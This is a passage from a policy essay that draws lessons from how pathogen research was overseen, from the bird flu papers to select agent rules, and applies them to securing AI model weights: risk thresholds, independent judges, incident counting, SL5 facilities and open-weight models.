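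The answer is to state an acceptable level of risk in advance. Suppose the rule is that a model needs no extra security if the chance that it doubles novices' success on a typical task is below 5%. The 2025 models fail because that chance is 13%. If an equally precise trial had found no difference between the groups, the chance would have been about 2%, and the models would have passed. A model that truly made no difference would pass a trial of that precision about 69% of the time, and a larger trial would raise that figure. The 2025 models would pass if the rule concerned a tripling instead.

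A company can meet a rule-out standard in practice. Anthropic did so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for Claude Opus 4 it ruled out the need for anything stronger than ASL-3.

Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if the stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic did not attach a number to "sufficiently far", so nobody outside the company could say what trial result would justify removing the protections, or what result would make it unreasonable to go without them. A stated level would protect the developer from critics who keep asking for more evidence and the public from a developer that accepts too little.

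Choosing the level still requires judgement. The trial measured success on laboratory tasks, and nobody knows how to convert a doubling there into a probability of an attack. The people who set the level would have to decide how much uplift they can tolerate and in which users, how confident they need to be, and how long a result remains valid. Hong and colleagues published their results nearly eight months after their trial began, so a harmless new model might be kept under unnecessary security for much of its commercial life before anyone could show that it was harmless.

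## Which lessons carry over to weight security, and which do not?

The pathogen decisions depended on the standard of evidence, as well as on when officials acted, who judged the danger, what anyone counted and which options were ready. Most of these lessons apply to weight security, but some need changing because weights differ from viruses and developers from grant holders.

### Who has compared the two fields?

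*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended studying how governments had handled dual-use chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology, to find solutions that worked and warnings about poor regulation.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who rewrote the NSABB's seven categories for language models, thought the board's dual-use guidelines had made little lasting difference to science, partly because scientists could not apply the wording. The guidelines asked them to consider scenarios that were "credible", "realistic" or "plausible", and others that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen kinds of damage. Experts had never agreed about risks and benefits either, and benefits are even harder to assess for a model that was not built to solve a particular problem. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommended the framework anyway, largely for its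 political value in acknowledging how much AI affects society. That may be a good reason to adopt the dual-use label, but developers cannot use the label to decide how well to guard a model's weights.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) makes a more practical but narrower proposal, which covers new pathogen data that developers could use to train biological AI models. The proposal is based on four principles from past American oversight.

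| Principle | Past problem |
|---|---|
| Clear rules that leave little to local judgement | Scientists had to decide what was "reasonably anticipated" |
| A neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor their patron | NIH funded research and also ran much of its oversight |
| Guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal | NIH committees could take months over requests for genetic data, and researchers could rarely appeal |
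| Rules for all scientists | Many rules covered only institutions with government grants |

An independent board created by Congress would write the rules. These principles are plausible readings of the history, but Bloomfield and colleagues did not test them by comparing systems that followed them with systems that did not.

The select agent programme is the closest biological equivalent to weight security. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) examines it for lessons about AI. Public and private laboratories that hold a listed pathogen must normally register, accept inspections and have a plan to prevent theft. Unlike the funding pause, these rules let scientists keep working with the pathogen while they guard it. From 2003 to 2016 the programme suspended or revoked 10 registrations, and about 300 institutions were registered in 2016. This shows that the programme enforced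 its rules, but nobody knows how many thefts it prevented.

### Fix the trigger before a disputed case arrives

The NSABB applied different tests to the bird flu papers in November 2011 and March 2012, and the manuscripts and the available options had also changed in between. Anthropic was better prepared in 2025 because it had already written down what would require ASL-3 safeguards. It could therefore protect Claude Opus 4 without first settling whether the model was dangerous.

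A trigger chosen early may be wrong by the time it matters. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy*, raises the question of how to write rules that will not become obsolete or restrict research they were never meant to cover. Both problems arose in biology. The 2014 pause also covered work on mice that could help test MERS drugs, and the select agent list covers known pathogens but misses most of the new ones that scientists might engineer. AI tests go out of date even faster. A score that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may be useless next year if every new model exceeds it.

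Canada has a partial solution, which Anderson-Samways and Acharya preferred to the American system. It applies strict rules to a list of dangerous pathogens and also requires a licence and a risk assessment for potentially dangerous work on unlisted pathogens. For AI, a list of test results could automatically trigger a required security level, and developers would have to assess other potentially dangerous models and justify protecting them less. The list would settle clear cases quickly. The assessments would bring back some of the judgement that Bloomfield and colleagues want to avoid, but a list alone would miss new dangers.

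Fixing the trigger in advance is therefore sound advice for weights, provided the rule also limits how the trigger can change. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in 2026 as its models approached it. A developer could avoid suspicion by applying any looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change, though a stricter threshold could apply immediately.

### Act before the irreversible step, and say what would end the measure

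American officials had few good options in 2011 because the bird flu papers were already finished. With weights, the irreversible step is theft, and the developer doesn't control when it happens. Weights are worth stealing as soon as training ends, and sometimes earlier, because developers save copies during training. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that the select agent rules apply during research and development, when AI models can also leak. Security therefore has to be ready before anyone can test the finished model, so the developer must rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

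A restriction based on a forecast can easily outlast its justification. Officials hoped to end the 2014 pause within a year, but it lasted more than three. Even so, the case for acting early is stronger for weights, because a mistaken precaution does much less harm if the work continues. The pause stopped experiments, whereas customers can keep using a well-guarded model.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of select agent researchers said they had to spend research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. It is unclear whether the select agent programme held back research overall, since a literature review they cite found the evidence contradictory.

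At the highest security level, the restrictions begin to hinder some kinds of work as a pause would. Under the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, computers with direct access to the weights would sit in an enclave inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. They would run only tested code with an approved digital signature. Large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted physical media, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

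Running a finished model is easier to secure than training one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build SL5 facilities for running models today with proven technology. But limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

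Stating what would end the measure therefore matters much more at SL5 than at SL3. A developer could promise to relax security if a sufficiently precise trial ruled out an agreed amount of uplift, or if someone openly released an equally capable model. Because someone could steal the weights as soon as the protection was gone, removing it should require evidence as strong as the developer would have needed to forgo it.

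### Separate those who judge from those who fund or build

Under P3CO, NIH decided which of its own projects to refer for review, and HHS could not check the ones NIH did not refer. An AI developer that judges its own model has a similar conflict of interest, but it also has a commercial reason to prevent theft.

Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that this commercial incentive is too weak. He says a company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its AI systems, and it falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. That level is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders.

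Independent judges are hard to find. Anderson-Samways and Acharya note that governments have struggled to hire AI specialists. Outside inspectors also create a security risk, because a thief could bribe or deceive anyone who knows the details of a company's defences. The select agent programme offers some reassurance about hiring, since it employs its own inspectors and Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought most of them had adequate expertise.

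Governments may also find it easier to judge security than uplift, because their intelligence agencies already know how to break into computer systems. Nevo proposes that American agencies stage attacks on strategically important AI systems every quarter, using state methods that commercial testers cannot replicate. These exercises would show whether the defences worked, but someone else would still have to decide which models needed those defences.

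The US government oversaw pathogen research mainly through funding, an approach that does not carry over to model weights. NIH can attach conditions to a grant, but the leading AI developers do not depend on grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis thought this left dual-use rules for AI without "teeth". Even in biology, CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* finds that research oversight mainly covers federally funded work.

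*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield et al., 2024) argues that voluntary promises are not enough, since society does not rely on scientists' voluntary agreements alone to protect research subjects or ensure that live Ebola virus is handled safely. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suggests that Congress extend dual-use oversight to private and computer-based research. A licence like the one for select agents would also cover developers without federal funding, because it applies to whoever holds the dangerous material. Independent judgement is thus as useful for weights as for viruses, but making it binding on private developers would take a law.

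### Count what the trigger catches

HHS could not show whether P3CO reviewed so few projects because dangerous work was rare or because officials missed some of it. The select agent programme kept better figures on the experiments it restricts, such as making certain pathogens resistant to drugs. From January 2014 to December 2021, it received 113 requests to do work that might be restricted. It found that 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment and refused 8 of those, so the review was more than a formality. More than four in five requests fell outside the definition, which suggests that scientists often asked when they were unsure.

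Similar figures would be less informative about weight security, because there are few leading developers and the most important event, theft, may go unnoticed. Suppose ten developers go five years without a known theft. That is 50 developer-years, so by the rule of thumb used earlier for laboratory infections, the true rate could still be as high as 6% a year for each developer. If half of all thefts go undetected, it could be about 12%, or more than one theft a year among the ten, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that the security worked.

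Regulators would learn more by counting events that happen often:

- failed break-ins;
- exceptions to access rules;
- successful staged attacks;
- models that came close to the trigger without meeting it.

Companies could report the details to the regulator confidentially, since a public list of weaknesses would help thieves, and the regulator could publish the totals. California's law, by contrast, requires companies to report a theft only after it has led to death or injury.

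Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, writes in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) that he opposes a ban like the one on gain-of-function funding. He does want government guardrails, starting with mandatory reports of AI incidents. He writes as if gain-of-function research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody has established, but his case for reporting does not depend on that.

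### Expect study to narrow a dispute rather than end it

The review during the funding pause could compare the risks of experiments but could not determine how likely an accident was, and later antibody surveys did not establish H5N1's fatality rate. These studies made some positions harder to defend, but officials still had to choose among the remaining ones.

Results about AI go out of date much sooner than results about viruses, although AI might seem easier to study because researchers can run randomised trials with people, as they did in 2025. A stored virus strain stays much the same while scientists study it, but four new leading models appeared during the 2025 trial. One trial also covers only a small part of the question. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report uplift separately for people with different expertise and for each of five tasks: finding information, planning experiments,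 troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. With four levels of expertise, that would mean 20 estimates for every model, which researchers could hardly finish before the next model arrived.

Even perfect estimates of uplift would not show how likely a theft is. The dispute over the 2014 pause was mainly about accidents, and laboratories can count accidents and study their causes. But past thefts are a poor guide to future ones, because a thief looks for the weakest defence and changes methods when a company improves it.

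Officials should therefore expect even less from research on AI than they got from research on bird flu. They can still make a study useful by setting a date for its result and deciding beforehand which security level will apply if the result is inconclusive. Officials can also act without agreement that the present danger is high. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security calls the current risks of combining AI and biotechnology low, but wants Congress to act because both fields are changing quickly.

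### Prepare options between full release and none

By March 2012 nearly everyone wanted to share the bird flu details only with approved scientists, but no agency had a way to do it. AI developers already have a similar option because they can let customers use a model on company servers without giving them the weights.

Developers could also give different users different capabilities. *ABC-Bench* suggests restricting help with evading safety screening of DNA orders for everyone, and offering help with designing DNA fragments or programming laboratory robots in tiers. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure research environments in which approved scientists run their code on sensitive data and take away only results that have passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY system already works this way for health records.

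Controlled access suits weights better than it suited the bird flu papers. WHO's experts thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what a redacted paper left out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes. The techniques used to build a model are more like a laboratory method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of them could leak in a short conversation and make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. A rival would still need data and computing power to use them, so guarding the weights is still worthwhile, but it won't keep the capability secret forever.

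Developers have fewer options for raising security quickly. The necessary measures could take up to five years, according to SecurityWeek's report on RAND's 2024 study. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard says companies must start now on buildings, hardware and organisational skills to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wants them to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo argues that preparing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them yet.

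But six months is a long time to leave a dangerous model under weaker protection, and full preparation is expensive. Nevo estimates that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He also suggests starting with small pilot facilities that run finished models. If a developer discovered after training that its model needed stronger protection, it could move the model to one of these facilities and serve a limited group of users from there while it prepared a larger site.

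Preparing such options is the most useful of these lessons for securing weights. A company with a dangerous model and no secure facility would have to accept the risk of theft or withdraw the model, because building the facility takes more than a few weeks. The board had a similarly narrow choice in 2012.

### What do open-weight models change?

All of this assumes that thieves cannot legally get an equally useful model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open models generally trail the best private ones by months rather than years. Security can therefore keep a particular capability from thieves only for a limited time.

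If open models caught up after nine months, preventing the theft of a private model would delay thieves by at most nine months. Five years of construction would be hard to justify for a single model, but a secure facility can protect each new model in turn, keeping thieves nine months behind the best models for as long as the gap lasts. That delay would be worth a great deal if the newest models were the first that could help design new weapons, and much less if they were only slightly better at explaining known ones.

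A sceptic could reasonably prefer to spend the money on vaccines or DNA screening, which would also protect against people who use open models. Securing weights can complement these defences, however, by giving defenders more time. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers found that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could evade the screening of DNA orders. The researchers disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised screening methods then detected the variants much better. A delay achieves little unless defenders use it to make repairs like this.

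The size of the gap also depends on what open developers choose to release. A rule that required one company to guard its weights but let another publish an equally dangerous model would achieve very little. The same trigger should therefore apply to storing weights and to publishing them. This would have drawbacks. Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn that dual-use rules could obstruct open science and be hard for less established research teams to comply with.

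Developers of open models can instead try to keep dangerous capabilities out of them. The team behind Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses known to infect people out of its training data. Other researchers then trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify SARS-CoV-2 variants that evade immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that restricting the data needed for such retraining would make open release safer. However, their proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not stop anyone from using data that is already public.

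Many specialised biological tools are already open, so better security at the largest AI companies would not affect them. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 specialised biological tools and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open, and the tools most useful for misuse were no harder to obtain than the others.
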